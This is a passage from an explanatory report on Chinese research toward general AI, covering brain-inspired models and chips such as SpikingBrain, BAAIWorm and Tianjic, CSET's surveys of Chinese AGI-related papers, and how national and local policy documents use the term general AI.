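CASIA set up a research centre for brain-inspired intelligence in 2015. Zeng Yi, one of its leading scientists, wrote with two colleagues in January 2016 that the goal of the field was to "eventually reach and go beyond human-level intelligence".

Zeng's group later built BrainCog, a software platform for spiking networks. *BrainCog* (2022) describes it as a set of building blocks for making AI systems and simulating brains. The group used it to simulate how fruit flies make decisions and how the prefrontal cortex briefly holds information. It also combined the components in an AI engine called BORN. The stated purpose is to "decode the nature of biological intelligence and create Artificial Intelligence". This aim is much broader than saving energy, but these demonstrations cover only a few separate abilities.

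Another CASIA team, led by Xu Bo and Li Guoqi, used spikes in large language models. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into two new models instead of training them from scratch. SpikingBrain-7B has 7 billion parameters, and SpikingBrain-76B has 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for any one token.

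The standard spiking neuron was unsuitable for models of this size. Calculating its charge step by step makes training slow and unstable, and a fixed threshold leaves some neurons silent and others firing constantly. The team therefore removed the leak and let the threshold follow the strength of the signal:

V_th = mean(|x|) / k

spike count = round(x / V_th)

For example, four signals of 0.1, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.3 have an average size of 0.5, so with k = 1 the threshold is 0.5 and the counts are 0, −1, 2 and 1. Setting k = 2 halves the threshold and gives 0, −2, 5 and 1, which preserves more detail but requires more spikes. A negative count stands for inhibitory spikes, which subtract from the next neuron's input.

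A chip designed for spiking neurons can spread each spike count over several time steps. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so the neuron would fire, stay silent and fire again, with each step representing a different power of two. On an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the software handles the whole count in one step. The neuron then does little more than round numbers, which engineers already do to make models cheaper to run.

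Most of the measured gain in speed comes from a different change. An ordinary language model uses attention, in which each token is compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. SpikingBrain-7B replaces this with two cheaper methods in alternating layers. One looks back over only the last 4,000 or so tokens. The other, called linear attention, keeps a running summary of fixed size:

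new summary = old summary + (key × value)

The key represents what a token is about, and the value represents what it contributes. The actual model also lets parts of the old summary fade. Doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation, but a summary of fixed size can lose details that full attention would find. Pan and colleagues compare the summary to human memory, which also compresses the past. However, linear attention does not need spikes, and other developers have used it in models they do not claim resemble the brain.

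In tests on NVIDIA H100 processors, SpikingBrain-7B began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5 when given a text of one million tokens. The widely advertised figure of more than 100 times, for four million tokens, is an estimate that the team made by extending a curve fitted to shorter texts, because it could not readily run Qwen2.5 on a text that long.

The converted models lost some of Qwen's ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The table includes the team's 2026 successor to these models.

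| Converted model | Original model | Text used in conversion | MMLU, converted | MMLU, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | About 150 billion tokens | 65.84 | 74.21 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B | About 160 billion tokens | 73.58 | 75.31 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B | 14 billion tokens, plus instruction examples | 69.06 | 72.45 |

The team measured these scores before turning the signals into spikes. In separate tests, spikes and simplified weights together lowered the 7B model's average score from 69.98 to 68.75 and the 76B model's from 73.04 to 71.33. These losses are small, so a language model can work with this kind of signal.

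Pan and colleagues also report that conversion took about 2% of the text usually needed to train a comparable model from scratch. Anyone who already has a good model could therefore make a brain-like one with much less text. But the team started with Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the result does not show that brain-like networks can learn general abilities from little data.

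The energy figures depend on hardware that few people have. The team calculated that the basic operation in its network would take 0.034 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 1.5 for the usual 16-bit arithmetic, a saving of 97.7%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes ideal behaviour from chips that work only when a spike arrives. Ordinary GPUs run on a fixed clock and can't take full advantage of the periods without spikes.

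Chinese officials may care as much about the choice of processors as about the neurons. The team trained both models on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, and one run lasted more than two weeks without interruption. The MetaX cluster used 23.4% of its theoretical computing capacity, compared with 25.8% for NVIDIA A800 processors in the same arrangement. This is good evidence that Chinese chips could handle such a job, and it does not depend on the models' use of spikes.

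### The 2026 successor

Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) needed much less training for *SpikingBrain2.0* but used NVIDIA A100 processors. They converted Qwen3-4B into a language model and also made a version that handles images. The two conversions together took fewer than 7,000 processor-hours, which 32 A100s could complete within nine days.

The new design is meant to recover the details that a fixed summary loses. Of its 36 layers, 26 use an improved form of linear attention, nine pick out the most relevant blocks of earlier text and read them exactly, and the last keeps full attention. Pan and colleagues compare this division to the way the hippocampus and the neocortex, two parts of the brain involved in memory, filter signals. But they chose the nine layers by experiment, replacing one layer at a time and checking where the test scores fell most.

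The model began its answer about ten times sooner than the original when given a text of four million tokens. It could handle more than ten million tokens on eight processors, while the original ran out of memory at that length. It was weaker at using long texts, scoring 50.87 on a test of finding and combining information in 32,000 tokens, compared with 62.28 for the basic version of Qwen3-4B.

The gap was much larger in hard mathematics. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, the reasoning version of SpikingBrain2.0 scored 33.33 and that of Qwen3-4B scored 76.67. After further training on the Qwen model's evaluations of its answers, SpikingBrain2.0 reached 46.67.

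Encoding the signals as spikes reduced accuracy by only 0.69%. In a simulation of a chip designed for the purpose, it cut power use by 46.5% to 48.1% compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. This saving is smaller and more believable than the 85.2% that the 2025 calculation gave for a similar comparison. Since neuromorphic chips, which are built on neural principles, are "not yet widely available", the team also made a version without spikes for ordinary GPUs.

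Both papers present the work as a gain in efficiency. The first aims to "drive the next generation of efficient and scalable large model design", and the second offers "a practical pathway" to lightweight models for devices with limited resources. Neither claims that spikes will lead to AGI. Several of the researchers belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Brain-Inspired General Intelligence Large Model, whose name refers to a more ambitious goal than either paper states.

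### BAAI's simulated worm

SpikingBrain uses a very simple neuron in a very large network. BAAI instead modelled a small number of neurons in great detail, based on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons, and scientists have mapped the connections between them.

The model, BAAIWorm, appeared in *Nature Computational Science* on December 16, 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. Lei Ma works at the centre, which is part of Peking University. The paper's senior author was Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at the university who has also led BAAI.

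*An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* describes a model of 136 of the worm's neurons involved in sensing and movement. The researchers first gathered data on the neurons' shapes, electrical behaviour and the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane. They divided each neuron into compartments so that the charge could differ from one part of the cell to another, then connected the neurons according to the worm's wiring map.

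At that point the model had the right structure but did not behave like a living network. A wiring map shows which neurons touch, but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. The researchers therefore used a computer to adjust both properties of the connections until the whole network's activity became realistic.

They gave this brain a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. What the worm senses changes the activity of its neurons, the neurons drive the muscles, and the resulting movement changes what the worm senses next. With this loop running, BAAIWorm moved towards an attractive target in a zigzag, as real worms do.

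That is an impressive result for a model built from the properties of cells, but the model reproduces only one main behaviour and leaves out 166 of the worm's neurons, more than half. Because the researchers fitted the connection strengths to produce the desired activity, those strengths may also differ from the ones in real worms. Applying the method to people would be much harder. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with up to 50,000 connections, and nobody has a complete map of them.

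The immediate purpose of the worm model is to understand how a brain, a body and an environment work together, but Huang has a much larger aim for this kind of research. In a 2019 review with two colleagues, which Hannas and colleagues translate, he predicted that within two decades brain-inspired computing would produce machines built much like a brain but with "performance far beyond the brain". On this view, engineers can copy the structure of a brain before anyone fully understands how it produces intelligence. The worm model is a fair test of that idea but supports it only partly, because the copied structure did not work until the researchers tuned it.

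### Tsinghua's brain-inspired chips

In brain-inspired research, chip developers speak most directly of AGI. Tsinghua University founded its Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research in 2014. In 2019, a team led by Shi Luping presented the Tianjic chip in a *Nature* paper titled *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*.

The team argued in *Towards artificial general intelligence* that there are two general approaches to AGI, one from computer science and one from neuroscience. Ordinary neural networks exchange precise numbers, while spiking networks exchange pulses over time. Engineers had built separate and incompatible hardware for each, which the team said was "retarding the development of AGI".

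Tianjic runs both ordinary and spiking neural networks. It has many small cores, and engineers can set the circuits in each core to handle either numbers or spikes. Signals can pass between the two kinds of network, so a designer can use each for a different part of the same job.

The team demonstrated the chip on a riderless bicycle. A single chip detected and followed objects, responded to voice commands, avoided obstacles and kept the bicycle upright in real time. These tasks suit different kinds of network, so the bicycle was a good test of the hardware. It was a weaker test of general intelligence, because the engineers chose the tasks in advance and supplied a network for each, and the bicycle could not have taken up a new task on its own.

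In *Professor Luping Shi's team published a cover paper in Nature*, Tsinghua University calls Tianjic the first chip of its kind in the world "to facilitate the development of artificial general intelligence". The team was slightly more careful in the paper itself, where it expected the chip to "stimulate AGI development" by leading to more general hardware. This would help AGI researchers only if the best route to AGI combines the two kinds of network.

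Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering voted the Tianjic chip one of China's ten leading scientific advances of 2019, according to Tsinghua University's *"Tianjic Chip" named Top 10 Science and Technology Progress News of China*.

In May 2024 the same centre presented Tianmouc, a vision chip, also in *Nature*. An ordinary camera records every point of every frame in the same way, so a fast camera produces a lot of data. Tianmouc splits the image into two streams, an approach based on human vision. One stream carries accurate colour and detail at a moderate speed, while the other carries only changes, at up to 10,000 frames a second, so that a machine can react quickly. The chip can reduce data by 90%.

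The team tested Tianmouc in a driving system, where sudden glare or a fast-moving object can make a normal camera fail. They present the chip as an advance in sensing and do not claim it as a path to AGI. A robot with general intelligence might well need such a sensor, but an ordinary self-driving car would need one too.

### The comparison with large models

None of these brain-inspired systems has matched the best large models in general ability. BrainCog's demonstrations cover separate skills, the worm crawls, and the bicycle performs a fixed set of tasks. SpikingBrain can handle many subjects, but most of that breadth comes from Qwen. In November 2016, a group of Shanghai neuroscientists expected "major breakthroughs in brain-like computers and brain-inspired artificial intelligence" by 2025. But the SpikingBrain models that CASIA published in 2025 scored below the ordinary model they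 were converted from.

Poo answers that the science is young. In 2019 he compared knowledge of the brain with knowledge of physics at the start of the 20th century. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the field, but it also weakens any forecast that brain research will soon produce AGI, because engineers can't copy principles that neuroscientists haven't discovered yet.

Poo also argues that designers who want AI to achieve human intelligence should find it useful to borrow from the human brain. In 2016 he, Xu and Tan Tieniu, another AI scientist at the academy, complained that AI lacked generalisability (通用性), because a system that had learned one task could not easily apply its knowledge to another. The criticism was fair at the time, but large language models have since overcome much of the problem using networks that resemble the brain only loosely. The better arguments for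 studying the brain now are that it still uses far less power and learns from far fewer examples.

Pan and colleagues on the SpikingBrain team give a more practical explanation for their model's lower scores. They attribute the gap in contest mathematics mainly to a lack of difficult training examples, and the gap in following instructions to limited data. The improvement from 33.33 to 46.67 after training on about 18,000 mathematics samples suggests they are at least partly right, but the teacher in that training was an ordinary Qwen model. In both SpikingBrain papers, training also starts from a finished model. A fairer test would train a spiking model and an ordinary one from scratch, on the same text and with the same computing budget.

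In 2020 Hannas and colleagues saw no sign that a breakthrough was near, though they found that some of the Chinese scientists involved believed brain research might one day lead to AGI. CASIA's later work has tied this research more closely to large models. If its methods for handling long texts efficiently prove reliable, companies building large models could use them without accepting the theory that intelligence requires a brain-like machine.

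## Surveys of Chinese papers and laboratories

BIGAI's simulated child and CASIA's spiking networks might be isolated projects or part of a much larger effort. Finding out requires counting laboratories and papers, and nearly all the published counts come from one team at CSET, led by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang. The team's studies from 2022 and 2023 cover the years before ChatGPT changed the field, so they don't describe the field as it is now. In 2025 the team turned to the narrower questions of why Chinese scientists doubt that large language models will lead to AGI and whether AI with a body might do so.

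### Thirty entries in 2022

In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues used Chinese public sources to identify which organisations were taking which steps towards general AI. They chose organisations for their professional standing, achievements, published research and declared intentions. The list has ten entries for each of three routes: machine learning with a lot of data and computing power, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips. CASIA appears twice, so the list covers 29 organisations.

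State-affiliated institutes make up only part of the list. The first group includes BIGAI, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Bohai University. Bohai's entry is mostly about one scholar, Liu Kai, who chaired sessions of China's annual AGI conference.

The third route, brain-computer interfaces, fits the idea of general AI least well. An interface may help a paralysed person type, or one day add to a healthy person's mental abilities, but neither use requires a machine that thinks for itself. The team could include such work because it defined general AI loosely, as software that works with more autonomy in unfamiliar circumstances, whether or not it resembles human intelligence.

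Wuhan University came second in 2020 when the team ranked organisations by the number of AI papers in CNKI, a large Chinese database, with 1,249. The team said this surprised them, although they had followed Chinese AI for years. The ranking covered every kind of AI paper, so by itself it was only a reason to look more closely at the city, as Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) did in *Wuhan’s AI Development*.

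The 2022 team predicted that BIGAI would be copied, first in Shanghai and then in the provinces. Institutes did follow outside Beijing with Zhu in a leading role. According to CSET, Peking University and the Wuhan city government set one up in Wuhan in late 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. Another later opened in Chongqing.

### How a paper came to count

In July 2023 CSET published the team's follow-up, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which compared scientists' public claims with the papers they had written from 2018 to 2022. The team listed abilities that AI lacked at the time and sorted them into twelve categories. The "awareness" category included moral reasoning and understanding other people's minds, which most people would associate with general intelligence. Others, such as "perception", "hardware" and "pattern recognition learning", covered a good deal of ordinary AI. The team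 also included a category for large language models but did not focus on them.

The team wrote Chinese and English search terms for each topic and ran them through several large databases. This produced about 500 documents. It threw out neuroscience papers with little AI in them, set aside many of those on brain-computer interfaces for another study, and scored the rest:

score = 2E + J + F + C + D

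A paper earned one point if the study's expert judged it significant, one if its journal ranked in the top half, and one if a national ministry or one of two national foundations paid for the work. It earned another point for being in the top half for citations and another for being in the top half for downloads, both adjusted for its age. A paper with three points counted as "interesting".

Suppose that in 2020 a group published a way to teach an image-recognition system a new kind of object from five photographs. The paper never mentions AGI, but a search for "few-shot learning" finds it. The team files it under pattern recognition learning, because people can learn from a few examples and most AI systems could not. The paper gets two points because the expert considers it significant, and a third because the National Natural Science Foundation funded it. The team then searches for other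 papers by the same authors.

CSET used the score only to choose which researchers' other work to look for. Papers with lower scores could also stay in the collection if they passed several rounds of screening for relevance. The hypothetical paper would therefore count as one of CSET's "precursors to AGI", even if it aimed only to improve an image classifier.

The searches for authors added about 130 papers, for a total of 506. The team then looked through institutes' websites, funding codes, recent papers from two big AI conferences and the work of leading scientists it knew from earlier research. The final set had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. CSET concluded that Chinese scientists were working on every area that might support general AI, and that their claims to be pursuing it were genuine.

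The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less so, because a paper that doesn't mention AGI can't show that its authors were aiming for it. CSET was also somewhat reassured that the same people and organisations kept appearing. Of the 20 organisations it had earlier identified as having an AGI focus, 17 appeared in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. But the team had searched specifically for scientists from its earlier studies and for papers that institutes featured on their websites, so those organisations were likely to be well represented.

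### Doubts about large models

Large language models dominated the field by January 2025. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined what leading Chinese scientists thought was wrong with these models and whether their doubts had led to research on other approaches.

Many of the critics have worked on the technology themselves. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thinks larger models still have a long way to go but that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world". Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, complains that large models waste computing power and don't truly understand the physical world. He also sees a problem in how they divide text into tokens, which is harder in Chinese because it has no spaces between words.

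Xu Bo of CASIA and the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo object that engineers enlarge the models by adding neurons, layers and connections, whereas a brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised parts. They suggest improving or replacing backpropagation, the usual training method, which traces an error back through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter. They would prefer rules closer to the ones by which connections between real neurons strengthen and weaken.

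Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, listed four flaws in large models: they need too much data and computing power, lose old skills when trained on new ones, reason poorly, and cannot identify when or why they are wrong. Large models went on to prove famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, so his criticism of their reasoning has held up poorly, though the one about data and computing power has held up better.

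Zhu goes further than most of them, comparing the achievements of China's large models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tang, Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the founder of BAAI, want to combine large models with other elements, such as a body, a brain-like design or explicit knowledge of physics. The quotations show that many prominent scientists doubt large models alone will be enough. These scientists have not necessarily given up on large models, and several of them build such models.

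To see whether research matched the statements, the team searched for papers published since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and large language models. It found 35 in CSET's database and 43 online, rejected 15 as off topic, and had its expert review the other 63. The expert chose 24 as examples of research on weaknesses that keep large models from becoming general.

Some of the 24 papers clearly fit that description. Ma and Zhu's *Brain in a Vat*, for example, is about what large models lack on the way to AGI. *Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning of Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*, by Ding, Zheng and Sun, fits less clearly. It is about adapting a finished model to a new purpose by changing only a small part of it. The team counts cost among the weaknesses of large models, which explains why the paper is included, but researchers who make these models cheaper to adapt may well support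 them.

Six of the 24 papers list Zhu as an author and ten list BIGAI as an affiliation, so the selection draws heavily on one well-known critic of large models. Hannas and colleagues reply, in effect, that scientists who criticise large models in public also publish research on alternatives, which makes their criticism more credible. That is fair, but the team did not count Chinese papers that treat large models as the best route, so it is unclear how many of the critics' colleagues agree with them.

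### The turn to robots

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) covers one alternative, embodiment, in detail. Embodiment had been one of twelve categories in the 2023 study.

The team also changed how it used its terms. In 2022 it rejected "AGI" as ambiguous and welcomed the Chinese 通用人工智能 because the phrase did not imply human-like intelligence. In 2025 it defined AGI as AI with the same cognitive abilities as a human and treated the Chinese phrase as its equivalent. The 2022 and 2025 studies therefore don't measure the same thing.

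Proponents of embodiment argue that a robot can check information against real objects, which should make it less likely to generate made-up facts. Networked robots can also share what they learn. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the lack of physical interaction in large models "a bottleneck on the path to AGI". Wang Yequan of BAAI and a colleague in Singapore write that embodiment is either an essential route to AGI or part of its definition.

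The team searched titles and abstracts from January 2022 to September 2025 for five Chinese and English versions of "embodied AI" and kept papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution. The number of papers began to rise steadily in the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Other researchers could repeat this search, but they could not reproduce the hand-picked collection of 2023.

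The jump came just after the premier's annual report to the legislature first mentioned embodied intelligence, so some of the increase may come from roboticists adopting a phrase that officials now favoured.

Much of the other evidence concerns robotics centres in cities from Shenzhen to Chengdu. A centre in Shanghai has a simulator that can train 100 kinds of robot with the same code, and one in Ningbo has a humanoid robot that works to a precision of 0.1 millimetres. Factories would want both even if nobody believed in AGI. Hannas and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that it is hard to tell how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will only make robots more useful, since embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI".

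### Beijing's share

| Institution | AGI "precursor" papers, 2018–2022 | Embodied AI papers, January 2022–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 | 26 |
| CASIA | 152 | Not listed separately |
| Tsinghua University | 139 | 43 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 | 7 |
| Zhejiang University | 61 | 17 |
| BIGAI | 39 | Not in the top 12 |

In the 2023 study, CSET credited five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70% of the collection. These are all the institutions in the table except Zhejiang University, which is in Hangzhou. But 587 is the sum of the five institutions' totals, so a paper with authors at two of them is counted twice. Such overlaps are common. Xu Bo runs CASIA and heads a school at the academy's university, and Yang Yaodong, another of the most prolific authors, works at BIGAI and Peking University. The five institutions' real share must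 be below 70%, but the exact figure can't be calculated from the published totals.

Beijing's lead is still probably real. The four most prolific organisations in the 2023 collection were all in Beijing, compared with only two of the top five in the 2022 ranking of AI papers of every kind. The comparison is rough because the ranking used only CNKI, while the collection also included English-language papers. Beijing also led in the later studies, with 76% of the Chinese affiliations on the 24 papers about large models and seven of the twelve leading institutions in embodied AI.

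BIGAI's absence from the embodied AI list is odd, because the institute is developing a simulated child that lives in a virtual home. The search covered only five phrases, and BIGAI's researchers may use other terms for such work.

### Ordinary machine learning in the totals

The categories are broad enough to include a lot of routine work. The 2022 keyword list includes "transfer learning", "anomaly detection" and "parameter", a word that could appear in almost any AI paper. It also includes "relative strength index", a measure traders use to follow share prices. That entry may be a mistake, since AI researchers use the same initials, RSI, for recursive self-improvement. Hannas and colleagues called the list a first attempt and were still deciding how broad it should be.

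For the 2023 study, CSET checked the results by hand and removed thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and city surveillance because the technology was not advanced enough. It kept some papers on recognising faces and emotions that used newer methods, and says that these partly explain the large number of papers under pattern recognition learning.

CSET defends its approach mainly by arguing that motive matters less than ability. It looked for work that leads to AGI "by design or default", and a footnote quotes Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour doesn't matter as long as it catches mice. If general AI requires learning from a few examples, a better way of doing this is progress whatever its inventors intended. This is a reasonable way to measure China's scientific ability, but it doesn't establish whether its scientists are trying to build AGI.

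CSET offers its spreadsheet and all 850 papers for inspection, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements used to select the papers. It reports no test of whether a second expert would have chosen the same ones.

### Activity, priority and the American comparison

A count of papers shows that people are working on a subject, but not how important it is to them or their funders, since an expensive project may produce three papers and a cheap one thirty. ETO, a data service that CSET runs, counted 459,932 English-language AI articles with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024, or about 77,000 a year. CSET's collection contains about 170 papers a year. Because the collection was only a sample, the share of AGI-related work could be much larger than these figures suggest, but nobody can calculate it from the sample.

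CSET also warns of an error in the other direction. Countries keep strategic research secret, so published papers may understate the effort.

CSET did not run the same search on American papers, and said only that a comparison with other countries would be useful. Without one, the count of 850 Chinese papers is hard to interpret. According to ETO, Chinese authors contributed to 25% of the world's AI articles and American authors to 14%. If researchers in both countries were equally interested in AGI-related subjects, 850 Chinese papers would correspond to about 480 American ones. A search that found 1,000 American papers would suggest that Chinese researchers were less interested.

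Independent counts from 2025 confirm China's overall lead in AI research but don't count general AI separately. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) describes a study of 2024 output. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds China rising as the United States and the European Union decline. It splits credit for joint papers among the countries involved, which avoids the double counting in CSET's figure for Beijing.

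Even basic counts of AI papers vary widely. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports that a white paper by two Chinese institutions and Springer Nature's research arm counted 273,900 Chinese AI publications in 2024. That is more than half of ETO's total for six years. If experts can differ this much over what counts as an AI paper, a count of "AGI precursors" will depend even more on who does the counting.

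### One team's work

Hannas and Chang worked on all of the CSET studies described here. Hannas used to be the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and the two have long argued that the United States should monitor foreign science more closely. The 2022 study set out the staff this would require, including the level of Chinese each person should speak. Their support for a monitoring programme gives them some interest in finding developments that would justify one. They answer that better information would also protect Americans from imaginary threats, such as the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

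Some critics do not see CSET as neutral. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names it among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race with China to AGI, and notes that Open Philanthropy funded it. This matters more for how the team frames its findings than for the accuracy of its counts. Before publishing its January 2025 report, the team had a CSET colleague, Helen Toner, challenge its argument as a "red teamer", and reviewers from RAND and Johns Hopkins University also read it.

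## What government documents say about general AI

Papers and laboratories show what Chinese scientists are working on, but not whether the state has told them to build general AI. National government documents contain little about this. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017, the summary of a Politburo meeting in April 2023 and the five-year plan of March 2026 each mention general AI in a single phrase. Cities and provinces have used the term more freely, sometimes in the titles of policies.

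### One phrase in the 2017 plan

The State Council released the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on July 20, 2017, with the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. General AI appears in a box that lists eight areas of basic theory, as the last of five research topics under the first area, "big data intelligence". The topic is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI". The State Council set no date for general AI, named no institution to work on it and did not describe what it should be able to do.

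English readers could easily miss the phrase because DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". It uses "general" for a different Chinese word, 共性, which describes a technology that many applications share. Someone searching the English text for general AI will therefore find a list of "key general technologies", such as language processing and computer chips, but not the passage on general AI.

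The plan set targets for the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Its scientific goals include breakthroughs by 2025 in AI that can learn on its own, and by 2030 in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but they do not include general AI.

In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk used this history in a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to build AGI. The Skeptic argues that a government can be fully committed to AI without aiming for AGI, and that Beijing's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

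In its AI plan, the State Council called for machine learning that generalises well and brain-inspired systems with common sense. It also called for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. This is the closest the plan comes to a human-level target, but it refers to people and machines working together, which doesn't require general AI. For example, a doctor using a good diagnostic program may do better than any doctor alone, even if the program can do nothing else.

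### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

On April 28, 2023, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. The published summary includes one sentence on general AI, just after a passage on electric cars, charging points and the power grid. In it, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create good conditions for innovation and take care to prevent risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). The sentence sets no target and assigns no ministry a task, but it was the first time that China's top leaders had used the term "general AI", as ChinaTalk's Skeptic concedes.

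OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier. The Skeptic thinks the leaders may have had large language models in mind. The Believer replies that people in the field were discussing little except AGI, so leaders who used such a term at an important meeting must have talked about human-level AI. The timing fits both accounts, since ChatGPT had prompted both discussion of human-level AI and a rush by Chinese companies to build a similar product.

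Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but could not offer it to the general public until the Cyberspace Administration had finished its rules for generative AI and granted a licence. Officials therefore acted first on the risks of a chatbot that anyone could use.

Party newspapers often explain short official phrases after the leadership announces them. A couple of months after the meeting, a *People's Daily* article referred to the Politburo's sentence and contrasted specialised AI with general AI, which the writer thought was still at an early stage. The Skeptic takes this as proof that the leadership meant systems able to do several tasks, not machines that could outthink people.

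The article supports the contrast better than the conclusion. In Kyle Chan's translation, the writer also equates general AI with "strong AI" that generalises as people do, and a program that can translate, summarise and write code does not necessarily meet that description. The writer seems to have seen the chatbots of 2023 as early steps that would lead to something much closer to human ability.

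The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology interpreted the Politburo's message more modestly, and evidently saw general AI as one promising industry among several. It included general AI in a new funding round, together with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects it described included data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

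### City and provincial policies

In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote the innovative development of general AI, a term that appears in their title. In one heading, the city calls for a technical system for "general AI such as large models" (大模型等通用人工智能), so it counted large models as general AI technology.

Under the same heading, the city also wanted to explore "new paths" to general AI through general agents, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI. It promised to support research on agents driven by values and an understanding of causes, including a unified theory, grading standards, a test platform, an operating system and a programming language. This agent research is very close to BIGAI's programme. The city also wanted robots to perceive and make decisions better in unfamiliar surroundings. For brain-inspired AI, it wanted researchers to study how neurons connect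 and encode information, and to apply the findings to new kinds of artificial network.

Beijing's officials thus used the term in two ways in one part of the document. They treated large models as a form of general AI that companies could already use, but they also called for a search for new paths, which makes sense only if true general AI does not exist yet. This may be because companies needed computing power and data for chatbots, while BIGAI and the brain scientists needed recognition for other approaches.

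Anhui, a province west of Shanghai, followed with a three-year action plan for general AI covering 2023 to 2025, and Guangdong adopted its own policy. ChinaTalk's Believer points out that Beijing and the two provinces were pooling computing power and data for large models, and that their plans go beyond language models to include brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning. The Skeptic answers that the details are mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

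Anhui's dates support the Skeptic's view. Three years is a reasonable time for a province to attract software companies and get large models into hospitals. The province is unlikely to have set the same deadline for human-level AI, because the best-funded laboratories in the world did not know how to build it.

In April 2025, Shanghai invited researchers to propose projects on general AI. A call for projects is more concrete than a plan because it funds defined pieces of work, but it is not much clearer about the ultimate aim. Applicants only have to show that their work fits the topic, so a team that wants to make large models cheaper and a team that wants to replace them could both apply.

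### National documents that leave the term out

The Politburo returned to AI on April 25, 2025, with a study session devoted entirely to the subject. Xi Jinping called for self-reliance and a focus on applications, and the published summary does not mention general AI. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, the plan's language on safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely mirrors Xi's remarks on risk at the session.

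Officials were still using the term. In the same month CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, produced slides on the "general AI industry" (通用人工智能产业). The slides described this industry with figures for the large language model market, which CCID expected to grow by 79.8% a year, and with foreign programmes such as the American Stargate data-centre project. An industry that already has customers and a growth rate can't be selling human-level AI, so CCID must have meant generative AI and large models.

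The next major national document, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* of August 2025, also doesn't use the term. The Chinese text sets targets for more than 70% of potential users to have new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of the "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The policy covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation.

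Premier Li Qiang's annual report to the legislature in March 2025 promoted AI+, the wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked about the report that AI+ means "AI + literally anything but AGI". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, whose stated goal is AGI, had met Li to discuss the report beforehand.

The AI+ document doesn't mention AGI, but this is weak evidence that the leadership had rejected it as a goal, because a policy on adoption has little reason to discuss long-range research. The lack of any mention in the published summary of the Politburo's study session on AI is stronger evidence, because the session would have been an obvious place to bring up human-level AI if it had been a national objective. However, the summary may not include everything the leaders discussed.

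Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, was more direct in early 2025, promising that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". His remark is consistent with the government's domestic documents from that time, though it may have been only diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington, as The Believer argues.

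### "Explore" in the 15th Five-Year Plan

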